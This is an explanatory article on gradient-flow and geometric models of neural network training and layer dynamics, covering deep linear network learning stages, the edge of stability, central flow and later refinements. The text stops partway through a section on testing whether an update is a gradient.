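# Geometric and gradient-flow models of neural network learning and reasoning: what they explain and what they assume

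## What does it mean to model a neural network as a flow on a manifold?

Geometric and gradient-flow models of neural networks treat a network as a point moving through a space. Depending on the model, the point represents either everything the network has learned or what it is computing at one moment. Some models only describe the point's path. Others give an equation for its velocity, in which the point always moves in the direction that decreases a single quantity fastest, and the geometry of the space determines which direction that is. Researchers have applied these models to training, to the passage of a signal through a network's layers, and to the reasoning text that language models write before they answer.

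### Parameters, hidden states and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. The function works in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using its own parameters, and produces a new list.

A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are usually words or fragments of words. At every layer, the network holds a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each token, called the token's hidden state. A hidden state of 4,000 numbers specifies a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, just as two numbers specify a point on a map. The network's parameters together specify a point in a far larger space.

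Training sets the parameters. It needs a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. A language model's loss is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually came next in its training text. The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla L$, points in the direction in parameter space that raises the loss fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, computes the gradient afresh, and repeats:

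$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the full set of parameters after $t$ steps, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step.

### Three clocks

Describing motion requires a time variable, and a language model has three candidates. Farid (2026) calls them clocks in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*.

| Clock | What moves | One tick | What stays fixed |
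|---|---|---|---|
| Training step | The parameters | One update of the parameters | The network's design |
| Layer depth | The hidden states of all tokens | One layer | The parameters and the input text |
| Token position | The text so far, and the hidden states that go with it | One new token | The parameters |

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer adds a correction to the hidden states it receives:

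$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + f^{\ell}(x^{\ell})$$

The function $f^{\ell}$ differs from layer to layer and includes attention, which makes each token's update depend on the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model outputs probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token from them, appends it to the text, and runs all the layers again. Each token step therefore contains a complete pass through the layers. Training changes the parameters that govern the layer and token steps, but the parameters stay fixed while a finished model generates text.

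Saying that a network "descends a potential" is therefore incomplete until we specify which variable counts as time. A falling training loss is a fact about the parameters, and is not evidence that hidden states descend any potential between layer 5 and layer 6. Hidden states invite this confusion because two variables can count as time for them. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) writes $h_t^l$ for the hidden state at generation step $t$ and layer $l$, which gives a grid of vectors. Following a fixed token through the layers of this grid gives different paths from following a fixed layer across the tokens.

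Farid also lists weaknesses in the comparison with classical dynamical systems. Layers play the role of time, but a network has only between 6 and about 100 of them, so theorems about long-run behaviour do not apply without modification. The data and the learning rate change during training. During generation, the text grows with every token, so the system never returns to an earlier state. When a model gets stuck in a repetitive loop, only its most recent tokens repeat.

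### Four claims, from a record of positions to a law of motion

The weakest claim is that the states form a trajectory, an ordered series of positions. This holds for any network and any choice of time variable. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) defines its central object this way, as the hidden states at one layer in the order the model produced them, for responses of up to 15,000 tokens. Researchers can measure the spread or length of such a path without assuming anything about what produces it.

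Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, use the stronger word "flow" for something close to this. They record a vector after each step of a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text a language model writes before its answer, and hypothesise that these vectors lie on a smooth curve. But a smooth curve can be drawn through any finite series of distinct points. They write that nobody can rigorously verify the smoothness because text is discrete, and that they are not claiming the computation happens in continuous time. Their curve has a velocity only at points along it, so this is a trajectory claim.

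A flow claim adds a rule that gives the velocity at every state, including states the network has not visited. The rule may also depend on time. Two runs that reach the same state at the same time must then continue identically. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, started from the layer update above and read it as an Euler step, the simplest way to approximate continuous motion on a computer: follow the current velocity for a short time, then look it up again. With more layers and smaller steps, the update approaches

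$$\frac{dh}{dt} = f(h(t), t, \theta)$$

Some networks compute their output by solving a differential equation, so the flow description is true of them by design. An ordinary transformer takes a small number of sizeable steps, and whether a continuous equation describes those steps well has to be tested.

Hidden states trace a trajectory from layer to layer, but they follow a flow only if their current position determines the next step. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li et al., 2026) tests this by reducing a document's hidden states at each layer to two numbers. The first is how far the document's average hidden state lies from that of other documents, relative to the spread of its own tokens. The second is the effective number of directions in which those tokens spread. If these two numbers alone determined the next step, knowing the displacement at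 the previous layer would not help predict it. It did help in 156 runs of untrained networks, where the fitted inertia coefficient (the share of the last displacement that persists into the next) was 0.287. In 8 trained models the coefficient was −0.001, with an interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.03.

So a flow in two coordinates roughly describes the trained models, on average, and fails for the untrained ones. The result depends on the reduction to two coordinates. In the full space, a rule must exist because the hidden states and the layer's parameters together determine the next hidden states exactly. The finding is interesting because two coordinates are nearly enough, though this assumes, as the authors state, that different layers acting on the same state have similar effects.

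A flow descends if some single number $J(x)$, computed from the state alone, falls along every path until the state comes to rest. Mathematicians call $J$ a Lyapunov function, and not every flow has one. For example, if the velocity at each point $(x, y)$ of a plane is $(-y, x)$, every path that starts away from the origin circles it and returns to its starting point. $J$ can't fall all the way around the circle, because it must have the same value when the path returns to the same point.

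On the training clock, the candidate for $J$ is known in advance, because engineers chose the loss and wrote the update rule to reduce it. Each step of gradient descent is an Euler step of the gradient flow $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$, though this doesn't establish how closely real training follows that flow. A standard language model has no such predefined quantity on the other two clocks, so a researcher who claims descent there has to find one.

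Even if a system always moves downhill, its direction is not fixed, because half of all compass directions from a point on a slope lead down. For example, in a round bowl with height $J = (x^2 + y^2)/2$, a state with velocity $(-x-y,\; x-y)$ starts from $(1,1)$ with velocity $(-2, 0)$ and spirals to the bottom, losing height all the way. A ball released at rest from the same point would head straight for the centre. The strongest claim is that the system takes the steepest direction down. Steepest means the greatest drop per unit of length, so this claim requires a rule for measuring length, called the metric. In a gradient flow with a stated metric, $J$ is called the potential.

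### Manifold, metric, geodesic, curvature

A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space close to each of its points. The Earth's surface is one, so a flat map works well for a town, though not for the whole world.

A Riemannian metric is a rule for measuring lengths and angles on a manifold, and it varies smoothly from point to point. For example, a hiker could measure distance by effort, so that a kilometre of marsh is longer than a kilometre of firm path, and wading across a current may be longer than wading along it. This changes the distances between places but not their positions on the map. In coordinates, the metric is a matrix $G(x)$ at each point, and a small displacement $v$ has squared length $v^{\top} G(x)\, v$. If $G$ is the identity matrix, this is Pythagoras' theorem. The matrix must be symmetric and also positive-definite, meaning that every nonzero displacement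 has a positive length.

A geodesic is a path that never turns left or right within its space, and any short enough stretch of it is the shortest route between its endpoints. New York and Madrid lie at almost the same latitude, but the shortest flight between them follows a geodesic that curves north on a flat map.

Curvature measures how much a manifold's geometry differs from that of a flat sheet. On a globe, a triangle that runs from the North Pole to the equator, along a quarter of the equator, and back to the pole has three right angles. Its angles add up to 270 degrees, while those of a triangle on a flat sheet add up to 180.

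Authors in this literature use "curvature" for the curvature of a space, the bending of a path, and the rate at which the slope of a loss changes. Zhou and colleagues use Menger curvature, which is one divided by the radius of the circle through three points of a path. It measures how sharply the path bends, and a path can bend sharply even in a space with no curvature.

### The Riemannian gradient flow

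With a potential $J$ and a metric $G$ in hand, the equation of motion is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -G(x)^{-1} \nabla J(x)$$

Among all small steps of equal length, as $G$ measures length, the step in this direction lowers $J$ the most. That $J$ can never rise takes two lines. The chain rule gives the first, and substituting the equation of motion gives the second:

$$\frac{dJ}{dt} = \nabla J(x)^{\top}\, \frac{dx}{dt}$$

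$$\phantom{\frac{dJ}{dt}} = -\nabla J(x)^{\top}\, G(x)^{-1}\, \nabla J(x) \;\le\; 0$$

The inequality holds because the inverse of a positive-definite matrix is also positive-definite. For the same reason, $J$ stops changing only where its gradient is zero. The argument uses no facts about neural networks, but it requires continuous motion (a finite step can overshoot) and a potential that does not change with time.

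Return to the round bowl. At $(1,1)$ the gradient of $J = (x^2+y^2)/2$ is $(1,1)$. Under the flat metric, $G = I$, the velocity is $(-1,-1)$ and the state runs straight to the centre. Now let $G = \mathrm{diag}(1, 10)$, so that movement along $y$ is costly. The velocity becomes $(-1, -0.1)$. After three units of time the flat flow has reached about $(0.05, 0.05)$, while the other has reached $(0.05, 0.74)$: it has nearly finished with $x$ and has barely started on $y$. Both end at $(0,0)$. The metric changes the path and the timing but leaves the minimum where it was, because $G^{-1}\nabla J$ vanishes exactly where $\nabla J$ does. (With several valleys, a different path may of course end in a different one.)

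The metric $\mathrm{diag}(1,10)$ is the same everywhere, so it has no curvature. Stretching the $y$-axis by $\sqrt{10}$ turns it into the ordinary plane and the round bowl into a long valley. The path isn't a geodesic either, because geodesics here are straight lines and the path bends. Much of what authors attribute to "curved space" requires only a metric that weights directions unequally.

*A Geometric Theory of Cognition for Machine Intelligence* (Ale, 2025), for example, proposes the equation above as a "universal dynamical rule" for cognition, with $J$ combining task cost, a penalty on complexity and prior constraints, and $G$ encoding how hard each internal change is to make. Ale derives fast and slow thinking from a metric with entries 1 and $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for a small number $\varepsilon$, which is the worked example with $\varepsilon^2 = 1/10$. The fast coordinates settle while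 the slow ones drift. Ale identifies the fast coordinates with intuition and the slow ones with deliberation, but the theorem would hold equally for a chemical reaction with a fast stage and a slow one. The prose is also inconsistent about geometry, since the introduction links high curvature to fast motion and the discussion links low curvature to rapid adaptation. In the equations, large eigenvalues of $G$ mean slow movement.

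Ale's experiments use agents that learn by trial and reward, with the equation built into the rule that updates their internal state. In a maze task with changing goals, two conventional agents earned slightly higher rewards and recovered faster after each change, but the geometric agent lost less when the goal changed. These results help assess whether the equation is a useful design, but they cannot show that a language model trained in the usual way obeys it.

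A theorem gives firmer support for a claim this strong about flows in training time. In *The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks*, Achour, Kohn and Rauhut (2025) studied networks whose layers slide small filters over an input, with no nonlinear operation in between. They proved that under ordinary gradient flow on the filters, the function computed by the whole network follows a Riemannian gradient flow. For inputs of two or more dimensions, this holds from any starting point, and the metric depends on that point. The metric here follows from the network's structure. These networks are very simple, though the results extend to shallow networks with one common nonlinearity.

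Elsewhere the metric is a choice. *Gradient flow in the kernel learning problem* (2025) calls it "part of the design" and describes the fall of the potential as tautological, which the two-line proof confirms. An observer who sees $J$ fall therefore cannot tell which metric is being used, or whether the motion is steepest descent at all, since the spiral in the bowl also loses height. One has to compare velocities, and it matters a good deal how much freedom to choose the metric remains after that.

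Modelling a real network as a flow on a manifold raises two questions. The first is whether the network's state changes as the equation requires, over whatever the model treats as time. If it does, the second is whether the equation explains anything about the network's behaviour or only redescribes in geometric terms a motion that researchers had already recorded.

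## How closely does training follow gradient flow, and what has the model explained?

Gradient flow has had its clearest success as a model of training in a network simple enough to solve on paper. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear operation between them. The network multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another, so it can compute only what a single matrix could. Its training is still nonlinear, because the loss depends on the product of the two matrices.

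### Learning in stages

Saxe and colleagues first split the training data into patterns. Each pattern pairs a direction in the inputs with a direction in the outputs, and its strength $s$ measures how strongly the two go together in the data. (The patterns come from the singular value decomposition of the input–output correlation matrix, and the strengths are its singular values.) For one pattern, let $a$ be the weight from the input direction into the hidden layer, and $b$ the weight from the hidden layer to the output direction. The network reproduces the pattern with strength $ab$, and the pattern adds $(s-ab)^2/2$ to the loss. Gradient flow gives

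$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab)$$

One unit of time here is $1/\eta$ passes through the data, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The quantity $a^2-b^2$ never changes along this flow, because $a^2$ and $b^2$ grow at the same rate. If both weights start tiny, their squares therefore stay almost equal, and we can set $a=b$. Writing $u=ab$ for the strength learned so far, the product rule gives $du/dt = (a^2+b^2)(s-u)$, which becomes

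$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u)$$

Growth is slow while $u$ is small, then fast, then slow again as $u$ approaches $s$. Solving the equation gives the time at which $u$ reaches half its final value, starting from $u_0$:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\,\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}$$

With $u_0 = 0.001$, a pattern of strength 4 reaches half its final strength at time 1.04, and a pattern of strength 1 does so at time 3.45. The stronger pattern climbs from 10% to 90% of its final strength between times 0.76 and 1.31, and the weaker one between 2.35 and 4.55. The loss hardly changes for about one unit of time between the two climbs. Gradient flow therefore predicts learning in stages, with the strongest pattern first and a plateau before the next.

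Depth causes these stages. In a network with a single layer of weights, the learned strength $w$ of each pattern follows $dw/dt = s-w$, so all patterns reach half their final strength $s$ at the same time, about 0.69.

The solution assumes that the input directions are uncorrelated and that the patterns do not interfere with one another. Saxe and colleagues tested how much interference matters by simulating networks that started from small random weights, where the patterns do interfere. The data were 32 items, each with 1,000 features, generated from a branching tree so that items on the same branch shared features. The predicted curves matched a linear network reasonably well. They also matched a network with a tanh nonlinearity (an S-shaped function applied to each hidden unit), although the researchers warned that this agreement probably depends on the task.

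The order of learning has been useful well beyond this setting. *Neural networks* (2023), a review, reports that later work on deep linear networks reproduced several findings about how children acquire concepts, including progressive differentiation, in which children learn to distinguish broad categories before narrow ones. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes that depth also biases these networks towards low-rank solutions, which are maps built from few patterns. The worked example suggests why, since a network stopped at time 2 has learned almost all of the strong pattern but only 5% of the weak one.

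This is an explanation in a fairly demanding sense, because the equation predicts the order and timing of learning from the strengths in the data and the starting size of the weights, with no fitted parameters. However, the network it describes can represent only linear functions.

### How a finite step departs from the flow

The exact solution describes gradient flow, but gradient descent takes discrete steps. The flow conserves $a^2-b^2$ exactly, but each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies it by $1-\eta^2(s-ab)^2$, so it shrinks slightly. This difference is negligible when the learning rate is small, which leaves the question of how large the learning rate can get before it matters.

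Take the simplest loss, $L(w) = kw^2/2$, a bowl with curvature $k$. Gradient descent gives $w_{t+1} = (1-\eta k)\,w_t$. To compare, write the flow as $dw/dt = -\eta\nabla L$, so that one unit of time corresponds to one step. The flow then multiplies $w$ by $e^{-\eta k}$ per unit of time. With a learning rate of 0.1:

| Curvature $k$ | One step multiplies $w$ by | One unit of flow multiplies $w$ by | After ten steps | After ten units of flow |
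|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.349 | 0.368 |
| 15 | −0.5 | 0.223 | 0.001 | 0.0000003 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 0.122 | 2.59 | under 0.000000001 |

At curvature 1 the two nearly agree. At curvature 15 each step jumps over the minimum and lands on the other side, but closer in, so descent still converges. At curvature 21 each jump lands further out than the last. Descent shrinks $w$ only if $1-\eta k$ lies between −1 and 1, which means

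$$0 < k < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

Here the threshold is 20. The flow has no threshold and converges for every positive $k$.

With many parameters, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) replaces $k$. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in parameter space, and the matching eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, $S(w)$. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges if the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, even if the curvature in every other direction is small.

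Barrett and Dherin proposed a correction to gradient flow in 2021. They looked for a flow that passes through the points descent actually visits. Suppose its velocity is $-\eta\nabla L + c$, with $c$ a small correction of order $\eta^2$. Over one unit of time the velocity itself changes, and this adds $\tfrac12\eta^2 H\nabla L$ to the displacement, where $H$ is the Hessian. To land where descent lands, the correction has to cancel that term, so $c = -\tfrac12\eta^2 H\nabla L$. Since $H\nabla L$ is half the gradient of $\|\nabla L\|^2$, the corrected motion is again a gradient flow, on the loss

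$$L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\nabla L(w)\|^2$$

The extra term penalises steep places, an effect researchers call implicit gradient regularization. In the bowl, the correction is accurate at curvature 1, where the corrected flow multiplies $w$ by 0.9003 and gradient descent multiplies it by 0.9. At curvature 15 the factors are 0.072 and −0.5, so the corrected flow still has the wrong sign. No correction of this kind could fix this, because a one-dimensional flow cannot pass through the point where it comes to rest, and at this curvature descent jumps over that point at every step.

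Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, tested the corrected flow on a small image classifier. While the sharpness stayed below the threshold, plain gradient flow tracked gradient descent closely, and the corrected flow tracked it visibly better. Above the threshold, both flows failed to track gradient descent, and nearly all the disagreement between descent and flow arose there.

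They also suspect a confounder in earlier evidence for the correction. Other researchers had added the gradient penalty to the loss explicitly and found that the resulting networks generalised better. But the penalty also lowers the sharpness at which gradient descent becomes unstable. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness levelled off at about 78 instead of 200. The better generalisation may come from this lower sharpness, in which case it is weak evidence about the corrected flow.

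### The edge of stability

This threshold matters in practice because real networks don't stay well below it. Sharpness tends to rise during training, a pattern called progressive sharpening. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and co-authors reported that full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, typically raises sharpness to $2/\eta$.

Cohen and colleagues give a typical case, a small vision transformer trained with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. The sharpness reached 200 around step 2,900. The parameters then swung back and forth along the sharpest direction, as the bowl predicts, and the swings grew until the loss rose. At that point the sharpness dropped steeply below 200 and the swings died down, whereas on a true quadratic the run would have diverged. The cycle then repeated. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the sharpness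 hovered around the threshold for the rest of training, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over the long run.

A toy valley shows what brings the sharpness back down. Let

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac12\,y\,x^2 - \varepsilon y$$

with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the learning rate still 0.1. The coordinate $x$ runs across the valley and $y$ runs along it. On the valley floor, where $x=0$, the curvature across the valley equals $y$. The loss falls as $y$ grows, so going downhill leads into an ever narrower valley, which is progressive sharpening in miniature. One step of descent changes the coordinates as follows:

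$$x \;\to\; (1-0.1y)\,x, \qquad y \;\to\; y + 0.1\left(0.01 - \tfrac12x^2\right)$$

While $x$ is small, $y$ increases by 0.001 per step. When $y$ is above 10, $x$ flips sign at every step, and once $y$ passes 20 these swings grow. When $x^2$ exceeds 0.02, the second update turns negative and moves $y$ back towards the wide part of the valley, so the swings limit their own growth. They shrink once $y$ drops below 20, and $y$ then starts to increase again.

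Damian and colleagues showed in 2023 that the same thing happens on a general loss, and called it self-stabilization. Let $\bar w$ be the centre of the swings, $u$ the sharpest direction and $x$ the current displacement along it. Then

$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) = \nabla L(\bar w) + x\,S(\bar w)\,u + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w) + \dots$$

The second term produces the swing. The third term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which standard analyses of gradient descent leave out. It points in the direction in which sharpness increases, so a step against the gradient reduces sharpness. The reduction grows with the square of the swing, so it occurs whichever side of the valley the parameters are on. Descent therefore keeps sharpness low, whereas traditional theory assumes low sharpness to explain why descent converges.

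### The central flow

Tracking every swing is hard because, with several eigenvalues at the threshold, the swings interact and the motion is often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues instead averaged over the swings to find the path of their centre. When one eigenvalue is at the threshold, the derivation takes three steps.

Average the expansion above over a stretch of time long enough to contain many swings. The displacement $x$ averages to zero, so the second term vanishes. But $x^2$ doesn't average to zero. Call its average $\sigma^2$, the variance of the swings. The centre then moves according to

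$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\,\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

The variance is still unknown. To find it, compute how fast the sharpness changes along this path:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\eta\,\langle \nabla S, \nabla L\rangle - \tfrac12\,\eta\,\sigma^2\,\|\nabla S\|^2$$

In experiments, sharpness that reaches the threshold stays near it. So set $dS/dt$ to zero and solve:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{-2\,\langle \nabla S, \nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}$$

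Only this amount of swinging exactly cancels progressive sharpening. In the toy valley, $\nabla S = (0,1)$ and $\nabla L = (0,-0.01)$ on the floor, which gives $\sigma^2 = 0.02$, the same balance point as before. When several eigenvalues reach the threshold, a covariance matrix replaces $\sigma^2$, and an optimization problem determines it. When no eigenvalue has reached the threshold, the matrix is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow.

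Substituting $\sigma^2$ back into the equation of motion removes from $-\nabla L$ the part that would raise the sharpness. The result is gradient flow confined to the region where $S(w) \le 2/\eta$. While one eigenvalue is at the threshold, the path follows the boundary of that region and descends as steeply as the boundary allows. This is a Riemannian gradient flow on a generally curved surface, with lengths measured as in ordinary parameter space. The learning rate therefore sets both the speed and the surface the path has to stay on, so two runs that differ only in learning rate can end in different places.

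At the edge of stability, the loss never rises along the central flow, which is the averaged path of training. The loss is therefore still a Lyapunov function for that flow, though it falls no faster than $\eta\|\nabla L\|^2$, the rate of plain gradient flow from the same point. The loss often rises on individual training steps, and its time average exceeds the loss on the central flow by $\sigma^2/\eta$ because the parameters are mostly on the valley walls rather than the floor.

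Cohen and colleagues compared the central flow with gradient descent on six architectures: a convolutional network, a residual network, a vision transformer, an LSTM, a sequence transformer and a Mamba model. The image models trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, and the sequence models learned to sort eight numbers. The researchers ran the flow and gradient descent separately from the same starting point and measured the distance between them in parameter space. Gradient descent generally stayed close to the central flow but moved far from plain gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the variance of gradient descent's oscillations.

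The agreement on variance is the most persuasive of these. The derivation assumes that sharpness stays at the threshold, so agreement on sharpness is expected. But nothing in the derivation was adjusted to match the size of the swings, and the formula predicts their size correctly even when they look erratic.

The authors report that the match worsens as the learning rate grows and when training produces very large spikes. It is also generally worse with cross-entropy (the standard loss for language models) than with squared error, and worse for networks whose activation functions have sharp corners, such as ReLU. More fundamentally, the flow sometimes applies the wrong force because third derivatives don't describe the loss well enough over the width of a swing. All the networks were small, since calculating the central flow takes far more computation than training does. The authors expect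 the result to hold at scale because others have seen the edge of stability in much larger runs, but nobody has tested the central flow at that scale.

### Adaptive optimizers

Most people train large networks with adaptive optimizers, which rescale each step using recent gradients, rather than with plain gradient descent. Cohen and colleagues derived central flows for two of these optimizers.

The simpler, Scalar RMSProp, divides the learning rate by $\sqrt{\nu}$, where $\nu$ is a running average of the squared length of the gradient. Its actual step size is $\eta/\sqrt\nu$, and it reaches the edge of stability when the sharpness equals 2 divided by that. Swings now act in two ways. They lower the sharpness, as before, and they also enlarge the gradient, which raises $\nu$ and shortens the steps. At the edge this gives

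$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\nu}} = \frac{2}{S(w)}$$

which is the largest stable step at the current point. The optimizer never computes the sharpness, yet on average its step size follows it.

It also follows that, at the edge, the learning rate no longer sets the step size and controls only how strongly the swings push towards flatter regions. A higher learning rate should therefore often slow progress at first and speed it up later, once the path has reached regions where longer steps are stable. To test this, the authors removed the push from the equations but kept the step-size rule, and the altered flow made slower progress over the long run. An intervention like this is better evidence that the model explains training than a close fit is, because it shows which part of the equation produces the effect.

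RMSProp keeps a separate running average for each parameter, and adding momentum to it gives Adam, which is used to train many language models. The central flow for RMSProp was somewhat less accurate. The step sizes usually approached the solution to an optimization problem involving the Hessian, even though RMSProp uses only gradients.

The authors note a drawback of the extension to Scalar RMSProp, whose central flow is not a gradient flow and doesn't immediately provide a quantity that always decreases.

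### What the 2026 models add

The central flow averages away everything that happens while sharpness settles at the threshold, and it is undefined where the sharpness at the centre of the swings exceeds $2/\eta$. Work published in 2026 partly fills both gaps.

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, treat two consecutive positions as the ends of a rod. One equation moves the midpoint with the average gradient at the two ends. Another makes the rod grow or shrink according to the gradients there. Because the model uses gradients at the actual endpoints, it can handle losses whose curvature changes across a swing. Take the bowl with curvature 21 and flatten its sides:

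$$L(w) = \tfrac{21}{2}\,w^2 - \tfrac14\,w^4$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, descent diverged on the plain bowl. Here it settles into a permanent oscillation between 1 and −1. At $w=1$ the gradient is 20, so a step of $0.1\times20$ lands on −1. Rod Flow predicts the oscillation's half-length of 1 exactly. The central flow gives no useful prediction here because the sharpness at the midpoint is 21, above the threshold of 20.

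Regis and Chewi reported that their model's accuracy on neural networks was comparable to the central flow's. They intended the model to describe the settled phase of the edge of stability, after the large initial swings.

Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, aimed at those first swings. Edge Flow tracks a centre, a direction of oscillation and a half-length $x$. The centre again follows the average of the gradients at both ends, and the direction turns towards the sharpest one. The half-length obeys

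$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \left(S - \frac{2}{\eta}\right)x$$

with $S$ measured at the centre, and with one step of descent taking $\eta$ units of time. Nothing in these equations forces sharpness to stay at the threshold. It overshoots, falls back and overshoots again, and the loss spikes as it does so. In Marion's example, a vision transformer, Edge Flow reproduced both the spikes and the oscillation of the sharpness. It is also cheap. The coarsest version costs about three times as much as gradient descent, with no eigenvalue decomposition.

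In the toy valley, Marion's equations make $x$ and $y$ cycle around the balance point. Each small cycle takes about 444 steps. The cycles never shrink, because the equations conserve the quantity $(y-20)^2/2 + x^2/4 - 0.01\ln x$. The central flow predicts only that $y$ rises to 20 and stops.

Edge Flow also fails on the flattened bowl. Symmetry keeps the centre at zero, where the sharpness is always 21, so the equation for $x$ makes the swings grow forever, whereas in real descent they stop growing at 1. Marion acknowledges that the derivation drops higher-order terms and doesn't apply to every loss.

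Another gap is that Cohen and colleagues never made the averaging precise. In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) asked whether the central flow is the limit of gradient descent in some regime. Berthier assumed that the loss is a steep valley plus a gentle slope of size $\varepsilon$, and let $\varepsilon$ go to zero. Letting the learning rate go to zero would instead send the threshold to infinity, and the edge would disappear.

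The motion then has three separate timescales: swings change sign at every step, self-stabilization takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, and travel along the valley takes a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. In the toy valley, for example, making the slope 100 times gentler makes the 444-step cycles ten times longer and the climb 100 times slower. In the limit, Berthier obtains the central flow for the slow motion, with the cycles as a correction of size $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The analysis also explains behavior that the central flow leaves out, including how the energy of the cycles drifts over training when one eigenvalue is at the threshold, and why fluctuations persist when several are.

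The models now look like one model viewed at different resolutions. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive both flows from a function of two consecutive positions, which Litman had introduced earlier in the year:

$$A(w,w') = L(w) + L(w') - \frac{1}{2\eta}\,\|w-w'\|^2$$

The function's gradient is zero where gradient descent is at rest and where it bounces between two points forever. A revised Rod Flow moves the midpoint downhill on this function and the half-length uphill. The half-length stops changing when the average curvature between the two ends equals $2/\eta$. In the flattened bowl, the curvature is 21 at the midpoint and 18 at the ends, and averages 20 between them. Replacing the loss with its quadratic approximation at the midpoint gives the central flow, which requires the curvature at the midpoint alone to equal $2/\eta$. Regis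 and Chewi describe the central flow as Rod Flow averaged over the self-stabilization cycles.

The revision also corrects an error that Marion had pointed out in the original Rod Flow, which did not capture self-stabilization at the onset of the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues had left out optimizers with momentum, such as Adam, and the revision extends both flows to them. In the authors' experiments, the new flows stayed close to the real optimizers from the stable phase to the edge.

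$A$ is not the potential of training at the edge of stability, because the motion goes downhill in one variable and uphill in another. Such motion is not a gradient flow, and $A$ can rise or fall along it.

### What remains unproved

No proof yet connects the central flow to the training of a real network. The original derivation is informal, and Berthier describes his results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence, because his method matches terms of equal size without bounding what it leaves out. He must also assume that the limiting path stays where sharpness is at most $2/\eta$, and this can fail. In the toy valley, a run that starts with $x$ exactly zero never oscillates, and $y$ continues past 20. Minibatch training, in which each step uses a random sample of the data, has no central flow so far.

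Progressive sharpening has no accepted explanation either. The central flow explains what happens when sharpness reaches the threshold, but not why the loss drives sharpness there.

The theory also doesn't explain what a network learns. Cohen and colleagues treat the loss as a black box, so their equations apply to six architectures without modification. The equations show that a higher learning rate keeps the path in flatter regions, but because of the black-box treatment they can't show how this changes what the network learns. Saxe and colleagues could predict which pattern a network learns first, but only for linear networks, and nobody has yet explained both the path and what is learned for the same network.

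In the stable phase, gradient flow follows gradient descent closely for thousands of steps, and no theorem explains why. The known bounds on the distance between them grow exponentially with time, at a rate set by the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian. They grow because the loss is shaped like a ridge along a direction of negative curvature, and two nearby paths on a ridge move apart. If that eigenvalue were −1, the bounds would allow an early error to grow by a factor of about ten trillion over 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. In practice errors grow far less than that, and Cohen and colleagues say the reason is unknown.

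## What does a gradient flow assume about the objective?

The central flow and its relatives describe networks that train on a fixed dataset with a fixed loss, so the potential is known in advance. Reinforcement learning and some other common kinds of training are less tidy. A gradient-flow model of them makes four assumptions:

1. Training has one objective, a single number for the whole system.
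2. The objective is differentiable, so it has a gradient everywhere.
3. The objective stays fixed during training.
4. The expected update is the gradient of that objective.

(An objective that training raises, such as a reward, also qualifies, because its negative is a loss.)

Differentiability is the least troublesome assumption. The loss of a ReLU network has sharp corners where no gradient exists, but training rarely lands exactly on one. A grader that marks answers 1 or 0 gives a reward with no useful gradient, but the probability of a correct answer changes smoothly with the parameters, so training can increase that probability instead.

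The objective often changes during training. In *Unit Tests for Stochastic Optimization*, Schaul, Antonoglou and Silver (2013) built more than 3,000 small test problems for optimizers, including some where the optimum shifts every ten steps. They point out that the objective inherently shifts in reinforcement learning, because prediction targets change as the estimates behind them change, and an agent encounters different situations as its actions improve. Every step can then lower the current loss even though no fixed quantity decreases. For example, if the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss moves in a circle, a parameter that keeps moving toward the minimum will circle too.

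### The symmetry test

Calculus gives a direct check on whether an update is the gradient of anything. Suppose a rule gives the parameters a velocity $v(\theta)$ that varies smoothly. If $v$ is the gradient of some function $J$, then $v_i = \partial J/\partial\theta_i$, and because the order of differentiation doesn't matter,

$$\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \theta_j} = \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial \theta_j\,\partial \theta_i} = \frac{\partial v_j}{\partial \theta_i}$$

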